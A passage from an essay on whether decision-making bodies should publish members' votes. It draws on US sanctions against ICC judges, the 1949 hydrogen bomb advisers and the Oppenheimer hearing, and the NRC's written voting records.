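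Another objection in the symposium was that the trilemma leaves out the court's authority as an institution. Judges may hide disagreement to make governments take their court seriously, even if none of them fears losing her job. Naurin's findings on compliance make this motive plausible. If that is their main motive, giving judges a single term would not persuade the EU court to publish dissents. The court has said that it would not object to longer, non-renewable terms, but such terms would not oblige it to name dissenters.

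Mauricio Guim tested the theory against Latin American courts. *Introduction to Symposium on Jeffrey L. Dunoff and Mark A. Pollack* lists his examples, which include Colombia's "faceless" judges, who tried dangerous defendants anonymously. Peru had similar courts for terrorism cases from 1992 to 1997. When the Shining Path guerrillas could not identify the judges in a case, they stepped up attacks on judges and prosecutors in general, and people soon leaked the names to save their own lives. In Colombia, faceless judges convicted more defendants overall but were remarkably lenient towards those powerful enough to obtain leaks.

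The same thing could happen without violence on a panel of three. If a government loses a case 2 to 1 and threatens to veto all three judges, the judge who sided with it has a reason to say so, which would reveal that the other two voted against it. The votes then stay secret only if that judge would rather lose her post than expose her colleagues.

### National loyalty when votes are public

Named votes let researchers measure whether judges favour their own countries. In *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?* (2005), Eric Posner and Miguel de Figueiredo analysed votes in the ICJ's cases since it began work in 1946 and found that judges voted for their home states about 90% of the time. If those states were in the right as often as their opponents, impartial judges would have supported them about half the time. States with a judge on the court may have better lawyers or choose their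 cases more carefully, but this is unlikely to explain a gap of 40 percentage points.

The figure doesn't show why judges vote this way. Some may want another term, and others may sincerely find their own country's arguments more convincing. Keller and Meier argue in *Independence and Impartiality in the Judicial Trilemma* that a judge's upbringing and legal training inevitably shape how she reads the law, and that this isn't improper influence. Keller was a Strasbourg judge when they wrote. Posner and de Figueiredo also found that judges tended to favour states about as rich as their own. Fear of their own governments doesn't explain that well, so a shared outlook probably accounts for some of the home-state voting too.

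Erik Voeten's *The Impartiality of International Judges* (2008) was more favourable to Strasbourg. Voeten used new data on dissents to compare how judges voted in cases against their own governments and against others. He found some evidence that judges with insecure careers were more likely to favour their own government, as the trilemma predicts for renewable terms. But he found no sign that judges systematically voted along cultural or geopolitical lines, and judges from former communist countries were more likely to find violations by their own governments. Judges differed most clearly in how much freedom they thought any government should have in applying human rights.

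Both studies support concern about national pressure, but neither measures the harm done by publishing votes. The ICJ judges might have favoured their home states out of conviction even if their votes had been secret. A comparison with the EU court would help, but it is impossible because that court keeps its judges' votes secret.

### A single term instead of a secret vote

If judges serve only a single term, a court can publish their votes and no government can refuse to reappoint them. Gersbach and Hahn also suggested single terms for the ECB. Hillman recommended a longer single term for the Appellate Body in her farewell remarks in 2011, and so did Lilia Bautista, another departing member.

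The drawback is that a bad judge stays until her term ends. Hillman would compensate by holding the institution to account instead of the individual. WTO members can already adopt a binding interpretation of a trade rule if they think the judges have misread it. This corrects the law for later cases without affecting the judge's job, though governments must first agree on what the rule means.

Secure terms can also provoke politicians into removing an entire court. Ecuador gave its Supreme Court judges life tenure, but politicians dissolved or replaced the court repeatedly between 1998 and 2005, on one occasion because of a single judge's conduct. Guim argues that a president who cannot remove the judge he dislikes has more reason to remove all of them. Life tenure adds to that reason, since an unwanted judge could otherwise remain for decades. If judges serve a single term of nine or 12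 years, an angry government can at least wait for the term to end.

Judges with a single term must still think about what they will do afterwards. Many at Strasbourg are young enough to need another job, and a government can offer a former judge a professorship or a seat on a national court, or stop others from doing so. Several judges told Dunoff and Pollack that the change to a single term had not removed this pressure.

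A judge's home government can also use the criminal law against her. Keller and Meier note that Strasbourg judges have immunity only for their official acts, so prosecutors can charge a judge with an unrelated offence when she visits home. Former judges have reported pressure over their work on the court, and in 2013 the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly called for judges and their families to have diplomatic immunity for life. Keller and Meier support stronger protection, but not for every offence, since some prosecutions clearly have no political motive. Immunity at home also doesn't protect judges from foreign governments, such as the United States, which has sanctioned judges of the International Criminal Court.

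Governments can punish a country for its judge's vote after the judge has left the court. In 1966 Sir Percy Spender, the ICJ's Australian president, broke a tie in favour of South Africa in a case about its rule over South West Africa, now Namibia. Spender did not stand for re-election, and Australia nominated Sir Kenneth Bailey, a respected lawyer who had helped draft the UN Charter. Other states rejected Bailey, largely out of anger at Spender. So a judge who cares about her country's standing, or her successor's chances, has something to lose even if she can't serve again.

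### Reasons without names

Courts that keep their votes secret still publish their reasons. A company that loses before the EU court can read why, and scholars can compare the judgment with earlier ones. If the judges ignored an argument, critics can show where the judgment should have addressed it. The United States based its complaint against the WTO's Appellate Body on that body's published reports, which contained no signed opinions.

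Joint reasons give the public something to examine besides the result, but they have limits. A text that 15 judges can all accept may avoid the point on which they disagreed, and nobody can tell which of them believed it. Joint reasons also let governments find fault with everyone who took part, as Chang discovered.

A bare authorization, unlike a court's judgment, comes without written reasons. If six of nine keyholders approve a dangerous machine by pressing a button, outsiders learn only that it is allowed to run. They can't tell whether the six studied the risk, misunderstood it or took a bribe. Secret votes therefore weaken accountability less in a court than in a body that issues approvals, unless that body also has to explain them in writing.

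## International Criminal Court judges sanctioned for their votes

Since 2025 the United States, which has never joined the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, has put half of the court's judges under financial sanctions, and in two cases it cited a vote as a reason. It did so even though ICC judges serve a single nine-year term, which by the logic of the judicial trilemma should let them publish their votes safely.

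### What the judges decide and publish

The ICC tries individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression. Its 125 member states have accepted its founding treaty, the Rome Statute. Panels, usually of three judges, vote on whether to open certain investigations, issue arrest warrants and convict defendants. Five judges hear each appeal, and the majority decides.

The Statute keeps the judges' discussions secret. But if they disagree on an appeal, their judgment must contain the views of both the majority and the minority, and any judge may add a separate opinion on a question of law. The Statute does not require the judgment to name the judges on each side, but the court names them anyway.

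### Thirteen people in 18 months

In February 2025 Donald Trump signed an executive order allowing sanctions on foreigners who help the ICC investigate or prosecute Americans, or citizens of certain allies, without their government's consent. His administration first sanctioned Karim Khan, then the court's chief prosecutor. It sanctioned four judges in June, and two more judges and both deputy prosecutors in August.

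The US government objected to two decisions. In 2020 an appeals panel had allowed an investigation in Afghanistan that covered American personnel as well as the Taliban. In November 2024 another panel had issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, over the war in Gaza.

On 18 December 2025 the administration sanctioned two more judges, Gocha Lordkipanidze and Erdenebalsuren Damdin. In August 2026 it added the court's president, Tomoko Akane, and a senior trial lawyer, Abdoulaye Seye. By then the list included nine of the 18 judges and four people from the prosecution, according to AP. On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the court itself.

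### The vote of 15 December 2025

The two judges sanctioned that December had just ruled on Israel's appeal over whether the ICC's prosecutor owed it a new notice of his investigation. When the prosecutor opens an investigation, he must notify the countries that would normally handle the case, and they then have a month to ask him to leave the case to them. He notified Israel in March 2021, and the lower chamber found that Israel did not ask in time. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and the start of the war in Gaza, seven member states asked the prosecutor to investigate. Israel argued that this was a new situation and required a new notice.

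The lower chamber ruled against Israel, and the appeals judges upheld that ruling by 3 to 2. The International Criminal Court's *Judgment on the appeal of the State of Israel* (2025) shows how each appeals judge voted.

| Judge | Country | Vote on Israel's appeal | Sanctioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomoko Akane (presiding) | Japan | Against | August 2026 |
| Gocha Lordkipanidze | Georgia | Against | 18 December 2025 |
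| Erdenebalsuren Damdin | Mongolia | Against | 18 December 2025 |
| Luz del Carmen Ibáñez Carranza | Peru | Dissented | June 2025 |
| Solomy Balungi Bossa | Uganda | Dissented | June 2025 |

Three days later Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, announced the sanctions on Lordkipanidze and Damdin. He accused them of taking part in efforts to prosecute Israelis without Israel's consent. JURIST's *US imposes sanctions on two ICC judges who rejected Israeli challenge* quotes him as saying that this included "voting with the majority in favor of the ICC's ruling against Israel's appeal".

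Akane had voted the same way, but the United States waited eight months to sanction her, and it is unclear why. Rubio attacked the court as a whole and mentioned no vote in the parts of his August statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *US imposes sanctions on ICC President Tomoko Akane*.

Both dissenters, Ibáñez Carranza and Bossa, were already under sanctions, so we can't tell from this case whether dissenting would have protected a judge who wasn't. Siding with Israel had not protected these two earlier. They dissented by name in April 2025, when the majority dismissed a first version of the same appeal, and Washington still sanctioned them in June over the Afghanistan ruling.

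Judge Solomy Balungi Bossa's second dissent did not get her off the sanctions list. In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Solomy Balungi Bossa* (Bossa, 2025), she found that the lower chamber had failed to answer one of Israel's arguments, and she would have sent the matter back. Eleven months later she was still asking an American court to lift the sanctions. A government that wanted to influence votes by promising relief from sanctions would have had good reason to remove her name, if only to encourage other judges to vote the same way.

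### Washington's case and the court's reply

The US government argues that the court has no authority over American or Israeli citizens because neither country has joined the Rome Statute. In a fact sheet, the White House also accuses the court and its prosecutor of having "unaccountable powers". The complaint has some merit, since an American soldier in The Hague would be tried under a treaty his government had refused to join, by judges it had no part in choosing.

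The court replies that it has jurisdiction over crimes committed on its members' territory, whatever the suspect's nationality. Afghanistan is a member, and Palestine joined in 2015. National courts work in much the same way. France can try a tourist accused of murder in Paris even if his own government objects. The EU adds that the ICC acts only when a country is unwilling or genuinely unable to do so itself, according to The Brussels Times' *US sanctions spark new clash with EU over global justice system*.

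Lawyers still disagree about whether states can pass this power on to an international court, and whether Palestine is a state that can do so. A judge can therefore get these questions wrong in good faith. Hillel Neuer, who runs the advocacy group UN Watch, defends the sanctions in JNS's *International Criminal Court judges lose bid to block Trump sanctions*, saying that the court's purpose does not exempt its own officials from accountability. The United States has few gentler ways to hold them accountable because it has no vote among the court's members. But sanctioning judges for a ruling punishes an honest mistake as severely as a corrupt decision.

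### What sanctions do to a judge

Beti Hohler, a Slovenian judge, described her life under sanctions to members of the European Parliament in 2026, according to *Living with US sanctions means living in constant uncertainty*, an article from the news site JusticeInfo. She lost all her credit cards immediately, and her Apple, Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal accounts overnight. A European bank she had used for decades told her the next day that it was closing her account. Even a payment in euros between two European banks may fail because her name is on it. Judges' families can't travel to the United States, and she said sanctions had disrupted relatives' education and work.

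Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, also lost her credit cards, and Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, stopped responding to her. "Your whole world is restricted," she told AP. She and Bossa say the sanctions froze their bank accounts in New York.

US law does not directly govern most of what a European bank does, but the bank could lose access to the US financial system if it ignores the sanctions. Dropping one judge as a customer costs the bank much less. Private companies therefore impose most of the punishment, often going further than they need to, and the US government gives up little by sanctioning another judge.

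The same vote can also expose one judge to more harm than another. Kai Ambos, a law professor at Göttingen, told JusticeInfo that France and Canada may be able to protect their judges to some extent, while weaker countries may not.

### Would secret votes have helped?

If the ICC had kept its votes secret, as the EU's Court of Justice does, Rubio could not have cited how Lordkipanidze and Damdin voted. He could still have sanctioned them for sitting on the case, because the executive order covers people who take part in a prosecution and the judgment lists all five judges on its first page.

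If the court had published the 3 to 2 count without names, there would have been ten possible majorities, and an outsider with no other information would have given each judge a 60% chance of being in the majority. But Ibáñez Carranza and Bossa had publicly dissented on a closely related question in April, so outsiders would have suspected the other three. To keep the majority secret, the court would have had to hide those earlier votes too.

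The appeals judges in the Afghanistan case ruled unanimously in 2020, according to *Judge Refuses To Block Trump’s Sanctions On ICC Judges* (Fredly, 2026). Hiding only the names would not have protected them, because a unanimous result shows how every judge voted.

Secrecy might still help a judge before she votes. Suppose votes are secret and Washington threatens to punish all five judges on a panel if it rules against Israel. A judge who sides with Israel then avoids punishment only if her vote changes the result. If each of the other four is equally likely to vote either way, there is a 37.5% chance that they split 2 to 2 and her vote decides the result. On a committee with 21 votes, such as the ECB's Governing Council, the equivalent chance is about 18%. Secret votes would therefore weaken the threat, but less than they would at the ECB.

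Much of the American campaign had nothing to do with votes. The four sanctioned members of the prosecution had no vote. Akane had presided over an appeal in April 2025 that was decided partly in Israel's favor, with the judges telling the lower chamber to reconsider Israel's challenge to the court's jurisdiction. By August 2026, all five judges from the December appeal were under sanctions, including the two who had sided with Israel. Secret votes might have changed only the order in which the United States sanctioned them.

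### From the judges to the whole court

On 13 July 2026 Rubio announced a campaign against the ICC as an institution, including diplomatic efforts to persuade its members to leave. The sanctions of 9 October went further by banning Americans from most dealings with the court. According to Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026), the US Treasury also issued a 180-day licence for transactions that keep the court running. The State Department said the licence would give member states time to make progress on American concerns.

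The licence expires on 7 April 2027. Rubio told allies he expected them to "rein in the court", according to JNS's *US Sanctions Entire International Criminal Court in The Hague* (2026). He directed this demand at the governments that fund the court and can change its powers, and no judge can meet it by voting differently.

Preparing for the deadline has already disrupted the court's work. According to Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions*, the court has replaced Microsoft products with open-source software and paid some salaries in advance, and Japan has paid its annual contribution early. A project providing medical care to victims fell more than a year behind after a partner organization withdrew because of the sanctions. The member states also moved their annual meeting from New York to The Hague, partly because sanctioned officials might not have been able to attend.

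Some governments are looking for concessions. Diplomats have circulated the idea of ending the court's power to prosecute sitting heads of state, and seven countries announced their withdrawal in the past year. Amending the Statute is slow because two-thirds of members must approve a change and states must then ratify it. Infokava cites an estimate that a vote could come in December 2027 at the earliest, eight months after the licence expires.

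This kind of pressure can influence a judge who doesn't fear for herself. If she believes that another ruling against Israel will close the court, she must weigh the case before her against the victims in Darfur and Ukraine. She would face the same choice under a secret ballot. The member states could also narrow the court's jurisdiction so far that the case never reached her.

### Laws, lawsuits and allies

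The EU's blocking statute forbids European people and companies from complying with the foreign sanctions it lists. Adding Trump's order to the list would give Hohler's bank a legal reason to keep her as a customer, but the bank would then have to choose between breaking European law and risking its access to dollars. On 19 October 2026 the European Commission said that the statute was still "on the table", but that it had not decided whether to use it, according to Anews' *EU weighs activating blocking statute to protect ICC from US sanctions* (2026). The Dutch foreign minister called the statute a "nuclear option", though his government had asked the Commission to prepare it. In *The Clock Is Ticking*, Reboul (2026) urges the Commission to act before the American licence expires.

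The judges have had little success in American courts. Prost, Bossa and Reine Alapini-Gansou, a judge from Benin, sued in June 2026. *World court judges sue Trump administration over sanctions* (Psaledakis, 2026) reports their argument that the sanctions were meant to punish and coerce them. On 23 November Jesse Furman, a federal judge in New York, refused to suspend the sanctions and dismissed all but one of their claims. He called the sanctions a sharp departure from America's long defence of international judges, but said his court was "not free to second-guess" that departure. The judges' remaining claim is that Rubio acted arbitrarily in choosing to sanction them.

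On the same day, Furman ruled that the government can't penalize Americans for giving evidence to the ICC, because the US Constitution protects their freedom of speech. In earlier cases, two American law professors had won the right to keep advising the prosecution, and an American prosecutor had obtained a licence to continue his work on Darfur. So far, American courts have given much more protection to Americans who help the ICC than to the foreign judges who decide its cases.

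Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions on ICC Put Global Justice at Risk* (2026) describes another challenge, which the organization and three other groups filed in August. They want the court to strike down the sanctions regime itself.

Friendly governments have mostly given only verbal support. Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and five EU countries jointly criticized the October sanctions. President Emmanuel Macron reportedly wrote to Trump on behalf of Nicolas Guillou, the French judge on the list. Thirteen current and former officials were still under sanctions in early December. They include Khan, who is no longer prosecutor, so sanctions don't necessarily end when an official leaves office.

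### Have the judges changed their rulings?

Because the court publishes names, outsiders can compare what judges did before and after they were sanctioned. Bossa and Ibáñez Carranza supported Israel's appeal in April 2025, before the sanctions, and again in December, after them. In October, they dissented when the majority refused to hear from lawyers for victims in the Palestine case, which seems unlikely to have been an attempt to please Washington.

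In April 2026, four months after Washington sanctioned him, Lordkipanidze argued that the ICC had no jurisdiction over Rodrigo Duterte, the former president of the Philippines, because the country had left the court before prosecutors properly triggered its authority. Newswav's *Dissenting Opinion* reports his reasoning. He had signed a dissent making the same argument in July 2023, long before anyone threatened him. Someone who looked only at his record after the sanctions could wrongly conclude that they had led him to argue for a narrower court, as Washington might have hoped.

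These few votes show no sign that the sanctions changed anyone's mind. They are weaker evidence about judges who have not yet faced a case that Washington cares about, and no evidence about cases that prosecutors decide not to bring. Ambos asks why the public no longer hears anything about the case against Netanyahu, and who would want to take it on. He also wonders why Germany nominated no candidate in the latest election of judges. The German government said its priority was winning a seat on the UN Security Council, but Ambos suspects that it may also have wanted to avoid having to protect a German judge from American sanctions.

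## The hydrogen bomb advisers of 1949 and the Oppenheimer hearing

A government can also punish people for advice the public has never seen. In October 1949 eight American scientists and engineers signed secret opinions against building a hydrogen bomb. Four years later, officials used those opinions in a case against the group's chairman, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, and took away his access to nuclear secrets.

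### What the advisers were asked

The five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ran the development of American nuclear weapons. The president appointed the nine members of its General Advisory Committee, none of whom was a keyholder, because the committee could recommend but not authorize. On the hydrogen bomb, even the commissioners only advised President Harry Truman, who made the decision.

In the autumn of 1949, after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, the commissioners asked the committee whether they should begin an all-out effort to build the "super". In this weapon, an atomic bomb would ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium was cheap and designers could keep adding more, so the only limit on the size of the explosion was what a plane or ship could carry.

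Eight of the nine members met in Washington on 29 and 30 October; the chemist Glenn Seaborg was in Europe. The General Advisory Committee (1949) estimated that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, though only a full test could show whether a design worked. No member would endorse a high-priority project, and all agreed that an all-out commitment would be wrong "at the present moment". They did not oppose nuclear weapons in general, and in the same report they urged the AEC to study how to make more material for atomic bombs and to work harder on bombs for battlefield use.

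The members disagreed about how firmly to renounce the super, so they attached two signed annexes. Oppenheimer and five others wanted an unqualified commitment not to build it. They argued that it might become "a weapon of genocide", that existing atomic bombs were enough to retaliate with, and that American restraint could set an example. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi condemned the weapon in stronger moral terms, calling it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but their advice was more conditional. They wanted Truman to denounce the weapon and invite other nations to pledge not to build it, and they thought the United States could probably detect another country's test.

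### The commissioners and Truman

The commissioners sent Truman their own advice in November, in a memorandum from their chairman (Lilienthal 1949, in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*). David Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth recommended against developing the bomb at that time. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly about controlling weapons of mass destruction, then build the bomb if the talks failed and the military agreed.

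Three commissioners added personal statements. Dean feared that a public renunciation would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly. Smyth doubted the bomb's military value and pointed out that Truman could reverse a refusal more easily than a decision to go ahead at full speed. The memorandum also listed who had signed each of the committee's annexes, so Truman could see the positions of all 13 people.

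The advisers met again in December, and none wanted to change their October advice. Truman rejected it in January 1950 and ordered a crash programme. A few months later, according to *The Oppenheimer Case*, an essay about the later hearing, Oppenheimer offered to resign as chairman because he doubted whether he should lead a committee working on a project he had opposed. He remained on the committee until 1952 and then became a consultant to the AEC.

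### The charge about the bomb

By 1953 different officials were reading the record. Dwight Eisenhower had become president, and in July he made Strauss chairman of the AEC. *The Oppenheimer Case* (Physics Today, 1954) reports that four days after taking office, Strauss took steps towards a new security investigation of Oppenheimer.

K. D. Nichols, the AEC's general manager, set out the charges in a letter of 23 December 1953 (*K. D. Nichols, General Manager, AEC, to J. R. Oppenheimer*). Most of them concerned Oppenheimer's communist friends and relatives, and his delay in reporting an indirect Soviet approach during the war. But in one long paragraph Nichols alleged that Oppenheimer had strongly opposed the hydrogen bomb on moral, technical and political grounds, had continued to oppose it after Truman's decision, and had persuaded other scientists not to work on it.

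In that paragraph, Nichols quoted the committee's estimate of a better than even chance from the secret report and set it beside the allegation that Oppenheimer had claimed the bomb was not feasible, as if the two were inconsistent. The majority annex had said only that success was "by no means certain", which is compatible with odds slightly better than even. Nichols also alleged that Oppenheimer had overstepped his role as an adviser by having both annexes privately distributed to senior staff at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, to turn the staff against the project. Secrecy therefore did not protect Oppenheimer, who was also faulted for showing his advice to colleagues.

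### How the hearing used the 1949 advice

A three-member board heard the case in private from 12 April to 6 May 1954. Its members were Gordon Gray, a university president and former secretary of the Army; Thomas Morgan, a businessman; and Ward Evans, a chemist. The witness list in *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* shows that six of the seven other advisers who had signed the annexes testified at his request. So did three of the five commissioners from 1949, including Dean, who had disagreed with him. The other two would vote on the case, because Smyth was still a commissioner and Strauss had returned as chairman.

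| Person | Position in 1949 | Part in 1954 |
|---|---|---|
| Oppenheimer | Never build it | Lost his clearance |
| Conant, DuBridge, Rowe, Buckley | Never build it | Testified for him |
| Cyril Smith | Never build it | Did not testify |
| Fermi, Rabi | Renounce it and seek a pledge from others | Testified for him |
| Lilienthal, Pike | Do not build it now | Testified for him |
| Smyth | Do not build it now | Voted to restore his clearance |
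| Dean | Try secret talks, then build it | Testified for him |
| Strauss | Try secret talks, then build it | Voted against him |

Roger Robb, the AEC's lawyer, used the majority annex to challenge Oppenheimer's account of his views. According to extracts in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer testified that the committee had told the commissioners its opposition could not be "unqualified and permanent". Robb then asked whether the annex he signed had said that a super bomb "should never be produced". Oppenheimer agreed that it had, and conceded that the opposition was to the whole programme, not just a crash effort.

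The annex was less absolute than that sentence suggests. In the next sentence, the signatories said mankind would be better off without a demonstration of the weapon "until the present climate of world opinion changes". An adviser who signs a few paragraphs at the end of a two-day meeting doesn't expect a lawyer to examine each sentence separately years later.

Robb also challenged Oppenheimer's claim that the committee had been surprisingly unanimous. He had a letter to Oppenheimer, written before the October meeting, in which Seaborg reluctantly leaned towards going ahead. Officials had taken the letter from Oppenheimer's files, and Robb questioned him about such documents without warning. Oppenheimer's lawyers complained that the government declassified some papers only when Robb used them, which could make ordinary lapses of memory look like dishonesty. The AEC had offered to let Oppenheimer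 read the minutes of the October meeting, but he did not accept.

The other advisers also had to explain what they had recommended. Fermi explained that he had wanted to "outlaw the thing before it was born" (Polenberg, 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, an edited version of the transcript). Robb's questioning of Fermi takes up no more than a page of the published transcript, while his questioning of Lilienthal takes up about 19.

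The secret record also helped Oppenheimer's defence. He read aloud from Fermi and Rabi's annex to show that respected colleagues had objected on moral grounds even more strongly than he had.

### Two votes against Oppenheimer

The board voted 2 to 1 against restoring Oppenheimer's clearance, with Evans dissenting. Gray and Morgan found him loyal, but they listed his conduct over the hydrogen bomb among four reasons for their recommendation. According to Time's *A Matter of Character*, they worried that he "may have departed his role as scientific adviser" by using his influence on matters beyond technical judgement. Evans replied that Oppenheimer had not hindered the bomb's development.

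The committee had stated its moral objections openly in 1949, and the commissioners had likewise told Truman that they would be remiss if they considered only cost and feasibility. Gray and Morgan's complaint would be reasonable if Oppenheimer had instead disguised a moral objection as a technical one. Someone can hardly give useful advice on whether to build a weapon that could destroy a city in one blast without considering what it would be used for.

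On 29 June the commissioners voted 4 to 1 to deny Oppenheimer access to secret data. The Atomic Energy Commission (1954) published the names on each side with the decision. Strauss, Thomas Murray, Eugene Zuckert and Joseph Campbell voted against him, and Smyth voted to restore his clearance. APS's *Oppenheimer's Security Clearance Revoked* recounts that the majority cited "fundamental defects of character" and associations with communists. The majority said they had given no weight to his opinions in the debate over the bomb.

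Smyth's public vote on the losing side of one of the most bitter security cases of the period does not seem to have ended his public career. He resigned from the AEC that autumn and returned to Princeton University, but in 1961 President John F. Kennedy appointed him to a senior nuclear post, representing the United States at the International Atomic Energy Agency, where he served until 1970. He may still have lost friends or influence under Eisenhower because of his dissent.

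### Was it punishment for the advice?

The AEC had considered most of the damaging information about Oppenheimer's past in 1947, before the dispute over the hydrogen bomb, and cleared him anyway. Nichols described him as the "most experienced, most powerful, and most effective member" of the opposition to the bomb, which suggests that his influence counted against him. His consultant's contract was due to expire on 30 June 1954, one day after the decision, so the AEC could have let it lapse. According to Time, one commissioner considered this but rejected it because scientists would still want to consult Oppenheimer about secret work.

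The case against Oppenheimer also included serious grounds unrelated to his advice. In 1943 he waited months to tell security officers that his friend Haakon Chevalier had approached him about passing information to the Soviet Union. He then refused to name Chevalier, and at the hearing he admitted lying about the episode. Someone who had never given an opinion on the hydrogen bomb might still have lost a clearance over this in 1954.

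The treatment of the other signatories is also evidence against the theory that the government punished people for signing. None of the other seven faced a comparable case, and Oliver Buckley, who had signed the same annex as Oppenheimer, was still on the advisory committee when he testified. Most likely, powerful people acted against Oppenheimer because of his opposition and used his past to do it. As in Lisa Cook's dispute with Trump, the official grounds can matter in themselves without being the whole motive.

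### A record open to the government

Secrecy kept the 1949 advice from Soviet intelligence and American newspapers, but it could not protect the advisers from their own government, which held the records and decided who could see them. The officials who had asked for frank advice could not promise how their successors would use it. Delaying publication, as the Fed does with its transcripts, would not have helped, because the government could read the records at any time. Similarly, anyone holding a key that traces anonymous votes could see how each person voted without waiting for publication.

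The secrecy also left the public less able to defend the advisers. When parts of the record came out in 1954, citizens could read the phrases Nichols and Robb had chosen, but most of the report remained secret until 1974. This is close to the arrangement Dal Bó considers worst, in which the people applying pressure can see a record that the public can't.

Leaving the names off the annexes would have made little difference. All eight members opposed an all-out effort, and this was stated in the report, so unsigned annexes would have hidden only which members wanted to make the renunciation conditional. Someone who knew only the 6-to-2 count would have given each member a one-in-four chance of being in that minority. Oppenheimer's colleagues also knew his views from years of conversation, so officials could have accused him of opposing the bomb even without a written record. The annex made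 the accusation easier to support and gave Robb exact words to use.

The witnesses at the hearing, who had testified behind closed doors, also lost their confidentiality when the AEC published most of the transcript in June 1954. *Special Oppenheimer Issue* (1954), a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, reported that members of Congress criticized the release of secret testimony and that scientists protested the board's verdict. Members of the advisory committee later told Strauss that the case had caused a grave morale problem in the AEC's laboratories. Scientists had good reason to be careful about giving unwelcome advice, but nobody measured whether they became less willing to give it.

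### What the signatures are good for

The signed annexes have helped historians judge the advice on its merits. Herbert York, a physicist who had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, examined the newly released report alongside the histories of the American and Soviet bomb projects. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, he concluded that the committee's advice had been basically correct. Others can read the same arguments, compare them with what happened, and disagree with him. The signatures also show that Fermi and Rabi favoured a conditional pledge, and that Oppenheimer and five colleagues signed the statement that the weapon should never be produced.

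The hearing transcript has been useful in the same way. In 2014 the US government released it in full and marked the passages it had removed in 1954 (Department of Energy, *J. Robert Oppenheimer Personnel Hearings Transcripts*). On 16 December 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the 1954 decision, citing the unfairness of the process. Oppenheimer had died in 1967 without regaining his clearance.

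## Reactor licences and pathogen experiments: recorded votes and an unnamed panel

In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission and gave its power to license commercial reactors to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which publishes its members' votes by name. In 2017 the US health department set up a panel to review experiments that might make viruses more dangerous, but it did not name the panel's members or publish their deliberations.

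### How the NRC votes on paper

The president nominates the NRC's five commissioners, and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms. They are keyholders, and when all five vote for or against a proposal, it needs three votes to pass.

Commissioners of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) usually vote in writing, a method called notation voting. Staff send them a paper with a recommendation, and each commissioner fills in a vote sheet separately, normally within ten business days. NRC's *Voting* (2016), a chapter of its internal procedures, allows them to approve, disapprove, abstain or not participate. They can also add comments and propose changes. A request generally fails if the vote is tied 2 to 2.

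A vote sheet can contain more than a yes or no. In January 2025 Christopher Hanson, then the chair of the NRC, voted on a new mission statement for the agency. His *Notation Vote Response Sheet* (Hanson, 2025) has his signature, the date, crosses beside both "approved" and "disapproved", and an attachment explaining his views. Three of the five commissioners also marked both boxes in a vote on reactor inspections, according to the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2026). Anyone who wanted to reward or punish them for that vote would have had to read their comments to learn what they had supported.

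The NRC normally releases the vote sheets with the final decision, and its website lists *Commission Voting Records (CVR)* back to 1997. It withholds some votes, for example when it can't release the paper being voted on. But a commissioner may release her own vote at any time, unless it contains classified or other sensitive information, so she can usually prove to anyone who asks how she voted.

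Decisions with legal effect on people outside the agency also require a public "affirmation session", where commissioners formally declare the votes they have already cast in writing. On 4 March 2026, they approved six items, including a permit for TerraPower to build a new type of reactor in Wyoming. NRC's *Affirmation Session* (2026) records that all five commissioners approved the permit. When the chairman, Ho Nieh, invited comments on the day's decisions, none of his colleagues offered any.

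### A split vote over a uranium site

The commissioners disagreed on 15 June 2026 about a site where Powertech has a licence to extract uranium. After Powertech applied to renew the licence, the Oglala Sioux Tribe and two other groups asked for a hearing, and the NRC's licensing board agreed to hold one. Powertech appealed to the commissioners, who upheld part of the board's decision and reversed the rest.

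Nieh supported part of the order but disagreed with the majority's decision to let two of the groups' objections, about the site's cultural resources, go ahead. By Nieh's account, the majority said that the NRC's next environmental study, after further talks between the parties, might resolve them. In the transcript, NRC's *Affirmation Session* (2026), Nieh compares further proceedings to "idling a car in the parking lot with no map". He replied that a federal appeals court had already settled the question and that the talks might fail again.

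All five commissioners, including Nieh, said "aye" that afternoon because they were only affirming votes the secretary had just described. Someone who heard only the roll call would have counted 5 to 0, although the vote on those two objections was 4 to 1.

The public record was less clear on 7 August, when the Commission approved an order on hearings for a uranium enrichment plant that the company Orano wants to build. The secretary mentioned no dissent, and all five commissioners again said "aye". Then one of them, Matthew Marzano, said that the order went beyond what Congress allowed and that he could not support it, according to NRC's *Affirmation Session* (2026). The public learned of his objection that day because he chose to speak. The official memorandum, NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), names no dissenter and lists commissioners' additional comments on the order as non-public.

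### Open meetings and where the discussion goes

The Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976 helps explain why commissioners say so little in public. It applies to federal agencies run by a group, most of whose members the president appoints with the Senate's consent. A discussion that settles agency business counts as a meeting if it includes enough members to take official action. The agency must normally announce a meeting a week ahead and let the public watch, unless one of ten exemptions applies. At the NRC three commissioners are enough, so two can discuss a licence privately, but a third may turn their conversation into a public meeting.

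The Act doesn't require an agency to meet. A federal appeals court held in 1978 that members may vote in writing instead, which lets them avoid an open discussion. But the Freedom of Information Act requires agencies with more than one member to make each member's final vote available to the public.

Welborn, Lyons and Thomas studied the effects in *Implementation and Effects of the Federal Government in the Sunshine Act* (1984), a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises on government procedure. They found that at least some agencies had shifted from group discussion towards separate work by individual members. In 1995 a special committee of the Conference similarly found that members were relying on written votes, conversations in pairs and messages passed through staff. It proposed a trial in which members could talk privately if they published a summary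 afterwards.

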